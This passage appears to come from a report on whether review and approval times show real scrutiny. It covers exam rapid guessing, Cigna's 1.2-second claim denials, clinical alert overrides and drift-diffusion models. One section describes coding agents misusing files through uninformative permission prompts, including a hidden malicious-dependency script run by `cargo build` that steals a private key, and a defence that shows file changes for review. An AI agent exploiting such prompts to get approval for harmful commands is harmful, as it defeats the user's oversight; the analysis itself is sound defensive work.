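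The test must also use data that the model did not see in training, and the result can depend heavily on how researchers split the data. Rzeszotarski and Kittur let the same workers appear in both parts. Only 21 people had produced the 185 noun submissions, and adding each worker's identity to the model raised its correlation with accuracy from 0.33 to 0.89. The model had then largely learned which workers were good at the task, which does not help predict a new worker's accuracy. Goyal and colleagues therefore also tested their models on workers who were absent from the training data. Their trace models did about as well on these workers as on familiar ones, so such models can work for new people, at least when the task and the marketplace stay the same.

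Changing the task is harder, because the same event can mean different things in different tasks. In the 2011 reading task, many successful workers copied and pasted their short answer from the passage, so a short typing delay went with better scores. In a task that requires an original explanation, pasting might well indicate poorer work. Changes in the interface cause similar trouble, since a model trained on long scrolling pages has little scrolling data to use if a new version puts each file on its own screen. Latifzadeh and colleagues found that a general-purpose model of mouse behaviour, pretrained on other data, produced worse predictions than one they trained on their search pages. They suggest that the general-purpose model's training data may have included few such pages.

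An organisation that uses such a model would have to keep planting known items to check whether the relationship still holds. Otherwise it would not notice if a redesign or a new team made the scores meaningless, or if reviewers learned to produce the right traces without reading.

### When the prompt omits the consequence

These measures all assume that the reviewer had access to the information needed to refuse a bad item. This is often untrue of coding agents' permission prompts. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 158 described confirmed harm and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. They listed "uninformative approval" as a cause in 31 of the 290, meaning that the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The reports are not a random sample of agent use, so this share does not measure how common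 such prompts are.

Some of these prompts are hard to read. When one user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a single word in a file, the user had to approve a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both words. A patient reader with some knowledge of the shell could work out what this does. Other prompts are short and readable but omit important effects of the command. For example, `cargo build`, a routine command for building software, can run a script that is hidden in a malicious dependency (someone else's code that the project relies on) and reads the user's private login key.

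For a prompt like this, as for the earlier request to run `setup.py`, the traces would be almost no evidence that the reviewer could have caught the fault, because the text is identical to that of a harmless request. A reviewer could still find the problem by inspecting the dependency, but that would happen in a different window and probably be recorded in a different log.

Zhong and colleagues propose changing what people review. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent run commands but holds back the changes until the user has seen a list of the files added, modified, deleted or renamed. It also prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files, since a leaked key can't be made secret again. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes for the user to review in the other three. With such a list, a record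 of what was on screen would at least show whether the reviewer had the consequences displayed. Planting a harmful change in the list would test whether they noticed it.

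## Very short times: when speed alone rules out a review

A very short time-to-approve is easier to interpret than a long one, because waiting and interruptions can only lengthen the interval. If a reviewer approved a document six seconds after it appeared on screen, they spent at most six seconds on it there. If the document takes two and a half minutes to read, they did not read it, unless they had already seen it somewhere else.

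### The reading-speed bound

The argument needs an estimate of how long reading takes:

reading time in seconds = 60 × number of words / reading speed in words per minute

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies of 18,573 participants in total and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. At a rounded 240 words per minute, a reader needs 150 seconds to read a 600-word document and can read only about 24 words, or 4% of the document, in six seconds.

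Many people read faster than average, so an average reading time is not a minimum. Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* gives a range of 175 to 300 words per minute for most adults, and puts the fastest confirmed speed with comprehension at no more than 800. The 800 figure comes from a laboratory where words appeared one after another in the same place, so readers did not have to move their eyes. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* gives 200 to 400 words per minute as typical for educated adults, and finds little evidence that anyone can combine very high speed with high comprehension.

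| Reading speed (words per minute) | Time for 600 words | Words read in 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 240 (about average) | 150 seconds | 24 |
| 400 (fast) | 90 seconds | 40 |
| 800 (laboratory maximum) | 45 seconds | 80 |

Six seconds is too short at any of these speeds. A 60-second approval is too short for an average reader but not for someone reading at 800 words per minute, so it is a reason to look more closely but isn't proof. An organisation could reasonably use the average speed to choose approvals for a second look, but it should use the highest speed if it wants to accuse a reviewer of not reading.

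The formula should count the words a reviewer must read to catch the faults that matter. People can disagree about that number, and it is often harder to settle than the reading speed. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have distinct modes of reading, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. A reviewer who only has to check the date and total on an invoice can scan. Someone approving the twentieth contract from the same template may need to read only the 30 words that changed, which takes 7.5 seconds if the software highlights them. Speeds measured on prose also may not apply to computer code.

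For very short items, a minimum reading time rules out almost no reviews. A developer can read the two-word request to run `python3 setup.py` in about half a second. If the script has 600 words and the developer approved the request two seconds after it appeared, they did not read the script in that time, though they may have read it earlier. Similarly, whether a doctor who closes a drug warning within seconds could have read it depends on how long the warning was.

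### Rapid guessing on exams

Researchers who study exams can set a time threshold from data, without assuming a reading speed. They want to separate the answers of students who tried from those of students who just clicked any answer, perhaps because the test did not count towards their grade or because time was running out.

Response times for a question often form two clusters, a narrow one at a few seconds and a broad one at much longer times. If the question has four options, answers in the fast cluster tend to be right about 25% of the time, which is what random clicking would produce. Schnipke and Scrams described this pattern in 1997, and Wise and Kong used it in 2005 to measure how much effort students were making. Without the low accuracy, the fast cluster might just as well consist of students who found the question easy.

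Schnipke and Scrams used a mixture model, which treats the observed times as a blend of two distributions. As *Testing the Within-State Distribution in Mixture Models for Responses and Response Times* describes it, one state in their model represents rapid guessing and the other represents real attempts to solve the question. In symbols:

*f*(*t*) = *π* *g*(*t*) + (1 − *π*) *h*(*t*)

Here *f*(*t*) is how common a response time of *t* is among all answers, and *π* is the share of answers that are guesses. The distribution of response times is *g* for guesses and *h* for real attempts. The researcher fits *π*, *g* and *h* to the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer that took time *t* was a guess is *π* *g*(*t*) / *f*(*t*).

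A threshold is simpler, because it treats every answer below a certain time as a guess. Researchers may set it in the dip between the two clusters, at the point where the two fitted curves cross, at a fixed fraction of the average time for the question (often 10%), or at the time where accuracy first rises above chance. In *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) tested five threshold methods on simulated answers. They note that some misclassification is inevitable because the two distributions overlap, and that researchers disagree about when to use each method.

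The overlap forces a choice between missing guesses and wrongly flagging real attempts. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 answers are guesses:

| Threshold | Guesses below it (of 200) | Real attempts below it (of 800) | Share of fast answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 180 | 16 | 92% |
| 10 seconds | 198 | 80 | 71% |

The result also depends on how common guessing is. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were guesses, and the five-second threshold flagged the same proportions of guesses and real attempts as before, it would flag 18 guesses and about 20 real attempts. A threshold that works well for a careless group could therefore be wrong about half the time when it flags an answer from a careful group.

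### A substitute for chance accuracy

Accuracy can't validate a cluster of fast approvals in the same way, because someone who approves everything unread is nearly always right when faults are rare.

Opinion surveys have a similar problem, since they have no correct answers. *A Response Time Based Latent Response Mixture Model* uses response times to estimate whether each respondent answered each screen carelessly, meaning that the answers depended little on what the respondent thought.

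An approval is equivalent to a chance-level answer if the reviewer would have given it whether or not the item had a fault. Organisations can test for this by planting faults. Suppose reviewers approve 40% of sound requests within three seconds. If they also approve 40% of faulty requests within three seconds, the fast approvals involved no scrutiny, because the faults didn't affect how often they occurred. If they approve only 4% of faulty requests that quickly, a brief look prevented nine in ten of the fast approvals those requests would otherwise have received. An organisation could repeat the comparison at several durations and set its threshold at the longest one for which the two shares are still about equal.

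The comparison should use only fast approvals, rather than all fast decisions. Rejecting a request usually takes longer than approving it, because the reviewer has to explain what is wrong. A reviewer who spots a fault immediately may still spend a minute describing it, so nearly all fast decisions would be approvals even if the reviewer was looking carefully.

### Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds

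The best-known real example comes from Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", in which software looks for treatments that do not match the diagnoses Cigna accepts for them. According to former employees, the doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

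In 1.2 seconds, a person can read about five words at Brysbaert's average speed, or 16 at 800 words per minute. The average time per claim limits how many claims the doctors can have read properly, even though it doesn't show how long they spent on any particular one. The share of claims that received at least *t* seconds can't be larger than the average divided by *t*. If reading a patient's file takes even 30 seconds, the doctors can have read at most 4% of the files, or 12,000 of the 300,000.

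The number of claims supports a similar conclusion without any timing data. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, which leaves roughly ten seconds per claim even if the director did nothing else.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple way of matching codes, which it applies after treatment to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that it automatically pays 94% of these claims and that medical directors review the ones whose codes do not match. It also told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

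Much of this disagreement is about what the doctors needed to read. A second or two might be enough to check whether two codes appeared together on a list, but the software had already done that. To judge whether the patient needed the test, the doctor would have had to open the file. ProPublica followed one patient whom Cigna refused to reimburse for a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor examined the medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and appeals would not provide a reliable estimate either, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

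### Review time as legal evidence

Cigna policyholders sued the company in July 2023, and the 1.2 seconds is so far an allegation in their case, not a finding. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) repeats the figure from the complaint because a judge ruling on whether a complaint is legally sufficient accepts its factual allegations as true. Cigna (2025) denied the allegation in its formal answer. It also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

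Drozd let part of the case continue for a reason that does not depend on how long the reviews took. The plaintiffs' health plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the software. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that Drozd rejected an interpretation that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On this reasoning, a longer wait before pushing the button would not help Cigna. A very short time could still be useful evidence that the director did not make the decision, but the plaintiffs would have to show what making it involved.

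Part of the ruling depended on whether denial letters existed. One of Cigna's medical officers stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this, so Drozd found that these three plaintiffs' insurance claims had not gone through PxDx and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on it. Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but allowed them to amend the complaint.

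The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) left two named plaintiffs in August 2026. The two sides were still gathering evidence later that month, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its last corporate witness was due to testify in mid-October. The two sides asked the court to set October 29, 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to seek class certification, which would allow them to represent other policyholders. The last brief on certification would be due in March 2027. The case shares witnesses with a second class action about PxDx, in Connecticut. At the time of the filing, the California court had not decided whether the denials were lawful.

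State insurance officials have also treated speed as a warning sign, without naming a minimum review time. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that any directors who were rubber-stamping the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting only seconds met that state's requirement of a "thorough, fair and objective investigation".

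The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. In guidance revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the group of EU data-protection authorities, said that a company can't avoid this rule by adding a token human step. Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance sets no minimum time, but a record showing that the reviewer had too little time to read the file could show that they did not consider all the data, provided they had no other opportunity to read it.

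### Experts and batches

An experienced reviewer might reasonably object that they do not need to read every word, and some evidence from testing supports this. *Identifying Ability and Nonability Groups* applied a mixture model to a test of finding language errors. The results suggested that a person either knows the relevant rule and can identify the error, or does not know it and gains nothing from more time. Finding errors in a text is fairly close to reviewing, so a fast and correct verdict is quite possible when the fault is on screen and the reviewer knows what it looks like.

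However, even an expert reviewer does not know what is in a passage they have not looked at. A lawyer may recognise a standard 600-word contract in six seconds, but would probably not notice a changed figure in the middle of it. The mismatched codes for the vitamin D test may have looked just as familiar to Cigna's doctors, but the information that justified the test was in the medical record.

Comparing fast approvals of sound and faulty items can show whether reviewers recognize faults quickly, provided that the planted faults resemble routine items. An experienced developer may take only a second to stop a command that deletes the whole disk. The same developer might approve `cargo build` just as quickly whether or not it runs a malicious script, so a test that used only conspicuous faults would overstate how well they catch less obvious ones.

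Batch approvals need a different correction. A reviewer who reads 50 short claims over 40 minutes and then submits them together leaves 50 decisions with the same timestamp. Dividing the time since the previous batch by 50 gives a fairer figure of 48 seconds each, although that time can include breaks and leaves out anything the reviewer read earlier. The calculation for the Cigna director does not miss earlier reading, because it counts every working hour in the two months, and the result is still only ten seconds per claim. It does not rule out that somebody else had read the files first. Cigna's ordinary procedure included screening by a nurse, but according to Muney, PxDx claims were not screened this way.

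## Drug-interaction and other alerts in health records: seconds before the override

Doctors make some of their fastest recorded decisions when prescribing software interrupts them with a warning. Suppose that a doctor orders an injected blood thinner for a patient who already takes another one as a tablet. The software checks the new drug against the patient's other drugs in a database of known interactions, finds this pair and opens a window that blocks the order screen. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or override the warning, which means dismissing it and prescribing the drug anyway. Some systems also ask for a reason. The log might then contain two lines like these (the values are invented):

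`14:03:11.2   alert shown        interaction: two blood thinners`
`14:03:13.6   alert overridden   reason: will monitor`

Alert dwell time runs from when the warning appears to when the doctor dismisses it, here 2.4 seconds. Little of that time passes with the warning unread, but the measure leaves out any thinking the doctor did before placing the order.

The doctor is approving the prescription, and the alert only warns of a possible problem with it. A doctor who already knows about the interaction can therefore scrutinise the order without reading the alert.

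### How researchers time an alert

McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, tested whether they could calculate dwell time from old log files. They used 25,965 drug-interaction alerts recorded over three years at an American children's hospital, covering 777 different interactions. The median dwell time was 8 seconds, and the range was 1 to 4,913 seconds. In the longest case, nearly 82 minutes, the prescriber had presumably left the computer or turned to other work.

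In a much larger study of other kinds of alert, *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) analysed 1.2 million pop-ups that 3,796 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners saw at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. They excluded drug-interaction alerts because they could not accurately time alerts that appeared during ordering. They also excluded any alert that stayed open for more than ten minutes. Most of the remaining alerts concerned missing data, billing or forgotten tasks. One read "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses." Only about 4% concerned patient safety.

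*A Tool to Retrieve Alert Dwell Time* (2021) describes a different method, used at a hospital in Taiwan. The hospital's prescribing system logged the alerts but not how long they stayed open, so the researchers installed a separate program that recorded which window was at the front of the screen. They then matched the two logs by computer, time and window title. About 12% of the alerts had no dwell time because some clinicians had shut the program down. One of the ten most common kinds of alert had a median dwell time of 0.027 seconds, which is too short for anyone to see and react to a window. Either the matching failed for those alerts or something other than a decision closed the windows.

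| Study | Alerts timed | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues | Drug interactions, children's hospital | 8 seconds |
| Elias and colleagues | Other alerts, hospital inpatients | 2.4 seconds |
| Elias and colleagues | Other alerts, outpatient clinics | 3.6 seconds |
| *A Tool to Retrieve Alert Dwell Time* | Mostly administrative alerts, outpatient clinics | 1.3 seconds |

Prescribers may well take drug interactions more seriously than paperwork, but that conclusion is uncertain because the studies also differ in software, staff, message length and the number of clicks needed to close a window.

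### What takes up the seconds

At Duke, clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. These are percentages of alerts rather than clinicians, so they mostly describe clinicians who see many alerts. The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them in total, while the busiest 5% of clinicians saw about 41% of all alerts.

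Dwell time depended heavily on how clinicians had to close the alert. Inpatient alerts that they could accept with a single click had a median of 2.2 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for those that required a typed answer or a menu choice. The outpatient medians were 3.5 and 6.0 seconds. Typing or finding a menu option takes time in itself, so the extra seconds do not show that people thought harder. Elias and colleagues suggest requiring several steps to close critical alerts, which would lengthen dwell times whether or not it improved decisions.

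Safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, twice as long as the others. Elias and colleagues see this as a sign that clinicians may spend longer on alerts that matter clinically. But they point out that safety alerts were also rarer, possibly harder to interpret, and more likely to require typing or a changed order. Comparing safety alerts with other alerts that closed in the same way would have accounted for some of these differences.

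Clinicians who closed an inpatient alert by modifying an order took a median of 3.1 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for those who cancelled or exited the alert. Changing the order is a fairly clear sign that the alert affected the decision, so a useful response can apparently take about three seconds. But clinicians may have done some of the work of changing the order after the window closed, and the dwell time would not include that work.

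Many of the messages were too long to read in the time recorded. The alert about a missing dosing weight has 36 words, which take nine seconds to read at an average speed, but the median time recorded for inpatient alerts about missing data was 2.1 seconds. Clinicians who had seen the alert before may not have needed to read it in full, only to recognise it and remember whether they knew the patient's weight.

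If people read alerts in full, longer messages should take longer. In the Taiwanese data, messages ranged from 4 to 278 words, but length had no statistically significant relationship with dwell time across the 100 most common kinds of alert. *A Tool to Retrieve Alert Dwell Time* suggests that doctors did not read the messages completely, regardless of length, which is plausible given the median dwell time of 1.3 seconds. However, longer messages also tended to be more frequent, and frequent alerts had shorter dwell times, so frequency could have hidden a small effect of length.

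In Taiwan, the kinds of alert that doctors spent longer on tended to be the ones nurses spent longer on too (a correlation of 0.74). Dwell time therefore depends heavily on the alert, so a hospital that ranked its staff by average dwell time would partly be ranking them by which alerts they received.

### Shorter times with repeated exposure

Dwell times tend to be shorter for alerts that appear more often. In McDaniel's data, the ten most frequent interaction alerts had a median dwell time of 7 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for alerts that occurred only once. Frequent alerts in Taiwan also had shorter dwell times, although the correlation was weak (−0.24). Because both results compare different alerts, the shorter times may simply reflect that common alerts are easier to deal with.

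Elias and colleagues tracked dwell time on a single alert that Duke introduced during their study. The pop-up, shown to some outpatient doctors whose patients had uncontrolled blood pressure, required them to acknowledge the reading and explain their planned response by choosing from a list or typing. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there.

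The doctors may have stopped reading the blood pressure value, or they may have learned where the right option was on the list. Six seconds is also the median for all outpatient alerts at Duke that required a typed or menu answer, so the new alert may just have become as familiar as the rest. The study does not report whether the doctors' answers or treatments got worse as they sped up.

Interviews support both explanations. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many said they could recognise an alert from its title, colour or layout, and some knew which alert was coming before it appeared. One had read an alert properly the first time, but by the next day had forgotten which drugs it mentioned and knew only that it was "not relevant to me". Others clicked through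 out of habit. Some became more careful after making a mistake, but one of them described drifting back into the habit after a long time without problems.

Experience had also made some of the doctors faster. More senior participants said they now needed less effort to respond appropriately, and one recalled often dismissing alerts as a junior without understanding why. McDaniel and colleagues found that resident doctors, who are still in specialist training, had longer dwell times than other prescribers. The residents may have read more carefully or needed more time to understand the same warning.

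Override rates can also rise with exposure to alerts. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (2020) followed one hospital for 18 months and found larger increases among doctors who received more alerts. These doctors probably also differ from their colleagues in specialty and workload, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exposure.

### An experiment with few or many alerts

Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, varied exposure to alerts directly. They recruited 127 university students of medicine, psychology or science who had never used a prescribing system, and told them the study was about how easy the software was to use. After 15 minutes of training, each student entered 60 drug orders for fictional patients into a commercial prescribing system.

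The students saw alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of these orders, which came to about 6, 30 or 48 alerts. The researchers also varied how many alerts were relevant, meaning that they pointed to a real error, such as an order for penicillin for a patient allergic to it. The students were to cancel the order if the alert was relevant and override the alert if it was not. The information they needed was on the screen and on their task sheets.

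All the students then entered the same 20 further orders, which triggered the same ten alerts, five of them relevant. Baysari and colleagues analysed only this second phase, so any difference between the groups should come from what the students had seen before.

| Orders with alerts in the first phase | Median dwell time in the second phase | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
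| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen few alerts spent about 50% longer on an alert than those who had seen many. Dwell time did not differ significantly between the medium and high groups, which suggests that most of the speeding up happened within the first 30 alerts. The relevance of the earlier alerts made no difference to dwell time.

Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students learned they could finish the task without spending time on the alerts. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Someone who overrode all ten alerts without reading them would have been right half the time, but even the group with the most exposure was right 86% of the time, so these students must still have been using the information about the patients. They may have spent less time than the low-exposure group because they had already learned how the alert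 window worked.

The experiment also found no association between dwell time and correct responses (*p* = 0.9). This is the most direct test of alert dwell time as a measure of scrutiny, but three-quarters of the dwell times in the second phase were longer than 6.6 seconds. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a two-second override in a hospital is as reliable as a ten-second one.

The analysis also combined alerts on sound orders, which the students should have overridden, with alerts on faulty ones. If slower students caught more errors but also cancelled more sound orders, the two effects could have offset each other. The odds of a correct response were 4.5 times higher when the right answer was to override. With 88% of responses correct overall, this works out at roughly 95% for sound orders and 81% for faulty ones, so the students passed nearly one in five of the errors that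 the software had flagged.

Hospital doctors might behave differently from the students. The students had little clinical knowledge, which probably made it harder to judge relevance and easier to miss an error, and their mistakes could not harm a real patient. The researchers told them to work as quickly as possible, to imitate the time pressure of a ward, and this may have encouraged overriding because it was the fastest way to complete the orders. The students also received no feedback, so they could not learn whether the alerts were reliable. Baysari and colleagues think this explains why relevance had no effect, and they note that doctors rarely get feedback on their responses either. But doctors who know their patients can sometimes see that an alert is wrong, so irrelevant alerts may affect them more than they affected the students.

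### When a quick override is right

Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Whether this is a problem depends on how many of the alerts deserved action.

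*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) reports that only about one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant to the patient or concerned a risk that the clinic was already managing, for example by monitoring blood tests. If these alerts were pop-ups, a doctor who handled every one correctly would override ten out of 11, or 91%, which is higher than the pooled override rate.

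Even warnings about severe interactions can be mostly unnecessary. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) examined 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those reviewed. Nearly half of the alerts concerned a single combination, two types of blood thinner. The software compared orders over too wide a time window, so it could warn about drugs that the patient would not be taking together. It also ignored test results that would have shown whether the patient was at risk.

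A doctor at that hospital who was switching a patient from one blood thinner to the other could reasonably recognise the alert and dismiss it within a second or two. Most such overrides would be right. But if the overrides that the pharmacists reviewed were typical, about 1,080 of the hospital's roughly 33,900 overrides called for a change. Frequent false warnings may make those cases harder to notice. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians overlook warnings that could have prevented harm.

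Other hospitals' overrides look much worse. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, reports a similar spread for drug-interaction alerts, with 0% to 95% of overrides appropriate. For allergy alerts, the range was 63% to 100%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so the spread probably comes more from differences in the studies' alerts, patients and criteria than from careless judging.

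With a range this wide, nobody can infer from a two-second override whether the doctor was probably right or wrong. The same dwell time might indicate a sensible shortcut at one hospital and a dangerous habit at another.

### After the click

The logged response can also be a poor guide to what happened to the patient. HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* reports on research by Allison McCoy and colleagues in which prescribers initially overrode 82% of alerts but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours. Some of those changes may have been unrelated to the alert, but a doctor can dismiss a warning in two seconds to finish the order, think about it on the way to the patient and then change the dose. Junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues said that some alerts they quickly overrode had been useful because they prompted a thought.

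A recorded acceptance can be just as misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) found that many doctors who appeared to accept an alert later prescribed the same drug again, so the researchers counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. At Duke, "accept" recorded only a click to acknowledge the message for many alerts.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined how to measure alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues recommend defining fatigue as a large, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By this standard, Baysari's experiment shows no clear sign of fatigue, because students who had seen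 more alerts responded correctly about as often as the others. The faster responses to Duke's blood pressure alert could reflect fatigue or skill, because the study measured only response time.

None of these studies compares the dwell times of appropriate and inappropriate overrides by practising doctors, or links dwell time to harm. Elias and colleagues could not determine whether time spent was related to an alert's effectiveness, and the program in Taiwan could not record whether doctors accepted the alerts. Harm would be especially difficult to study. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patient outcomes as unproven. A benefit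 from reading the alerts for a few seconds longer would be even harder to detect than a benefit from showing them.

Appropriateness would be easier to study. A hospital where pharmacists already review overrides could record the dwell time of each one and hide it from the pharmacists while they judge the override. Researchers could then compare the dwell times of appropriate and inappropriate overrides of the same alert, where the doctors used the same number of clicks and had seen the alert about equally often. If the inappropriate overrides were mostly faster, the hospital could use dwell time to choose which overrides its pharmacists check first.

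## Why a long decision time does not show careful thought

Even if inappropriate overrides turned out to be the fastest, a hospital could not assume that the slow ones were careful. A long decision time may include waiting or interruptions. Even when only working time is counted, people slow down both when they are being careful and when they can't make sense of what they are looking at. In a mathematical model that psychologists use for quick decisions, these two causes can produce similar times with very different error rates.

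### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as the accumulation of noisy evidence. Imagine a reviewer who must decide whether a code change is sound or faulty, and who starts with no leaning either way. Each moment of reading adds a little to a running total, *x*. Evidence for the correct verdict raises the total, and evidence for the wrong verdict lowers it. On average the total rises at a rate *v*, but random noise keeps pushing it up and down. If it reaches +*a*, the reviewer gives the correct verdict. If it reaches −*a* first, they give the wrong one. In symbols, with the noise scaled to one unit:

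d*x* = *v* d*t* + d*W*, starting from *x* = 0

Here d*W* is noise with mean 0 and variance d*t*. The drift rate *v* is how fast the reviewer picks up useful evidence, which depends on their skill and on how clear the item is. The threshold *a* is how much evidence they require before deciding, which represents their caution.

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for how often such a reviewer is wrong and how long they take:

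error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2*av*))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If sound and faulty items are equally common, the odds that the verdict is right are e^(2*av*) to 1 once the total reaches a threshold, which gives the formula for the error rate. The average total at the moment of decision is then *a* × (1 − error rate) − *a* × error rate, which simplifies to *a* × tanh(*av*). Since the total rises by *v* per unit of time on average, the average decision time is *a* × tanh(*av*) / *v*.

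The following table applies the formulas to three invented reviewers. The time units are arbitrary.

| Reviewer | Caution (*a*) | Uptake of evidence (*v*) | Mean time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 1% |
| Hasty | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 18% |
| Struggling | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 35% |

The careful reviewer takes longer than the hasty one and is right more often, so time would be a good guide to quality if an organisation employed only those two. The struggling reviewer is as cautious as the careful one and takes more than twice as long, but is wrong more often, about a third of the time, because they get so little from what they read. Someone who got nothing from it (*v* = 0) would take slightly longer still, 2.25 units, and be right only half the time.

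Reviewers with similar decision times can also differ greatly in accuracy. If the struggling reviewer lowered their threshold to 1, their mean time would fall to 0.99, almost the same as the careful reviewer's, but their error rate would be 40%, compared with the careful reviewer's 1%. Raising the threshold to 3 would cut errors from 35% to 23% but increase the mean time from 2.2 to 8.1. Bogacz and colleagues show that the model's procedure is already the fastest possible for any given error rate, so a better way of weighing the evidence would make little difference. The struggling reviewer needs better evidence, which could come from training or a clearer display of the change.

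The model also casts doubt on comparisons among one person's own decisions. If *a* and *v* stay the same, right and wrong verdicts take equally long on average. But *v* usually varies between items, and Bogacz and colleagues explain that errors then tend to be slower than correct answers, because most of them occur on the hard items. For example, if a reviewer with a threshold of 1.5 sees equal numbers of clear items (*v* = 1.5) and obscure ones (*v* = 0.2), their correct verdicts take 1.45 units on average and their wrong ones 2.15. Errors can instead be faster if the reviewer begins some decisions already leaning towards one verdict, because a little noise can then carry them to the nearer threshold.

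### Separating caution from the quality of evidence

Researchers who know the right answers can estimate *a* and *v* from a person's results. The simplest method requires only the share of correct answers, *R*, and the mean and variance of the times those answers took. *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* (Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove, 2025) builds on this method.

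Accuracy alone gives the product of caution and uptake, because ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)) = 2*av*. The careful reviewer's 98.9% accuracy means that *av* is 2.25. That could come from *a* = 1.5 and *v* = 1.5, but also from an extremely cautious person with *a* = 4.5 and *v* = 0.5. The second person's decision times would be nine times as long and nine times as spread out. The mean time is not enough to tell them apart, since it includes time for things other than deciding, such as taking in the display and moving a hand to the mouse. The method treats this extra time as constant, so it does not affect the spread. Writing *L* for ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)) and *V* for the variance, and assuming that the person is right more than half the time:

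*v* = [*L* (*R*²*L* − *RL* + *R* − ½) / *V*]^(1/4) and *a* = *L* / (2*v*)

The researcher then subtracts the predicted decision time from the observed mean, and what remains is the non-decision time.

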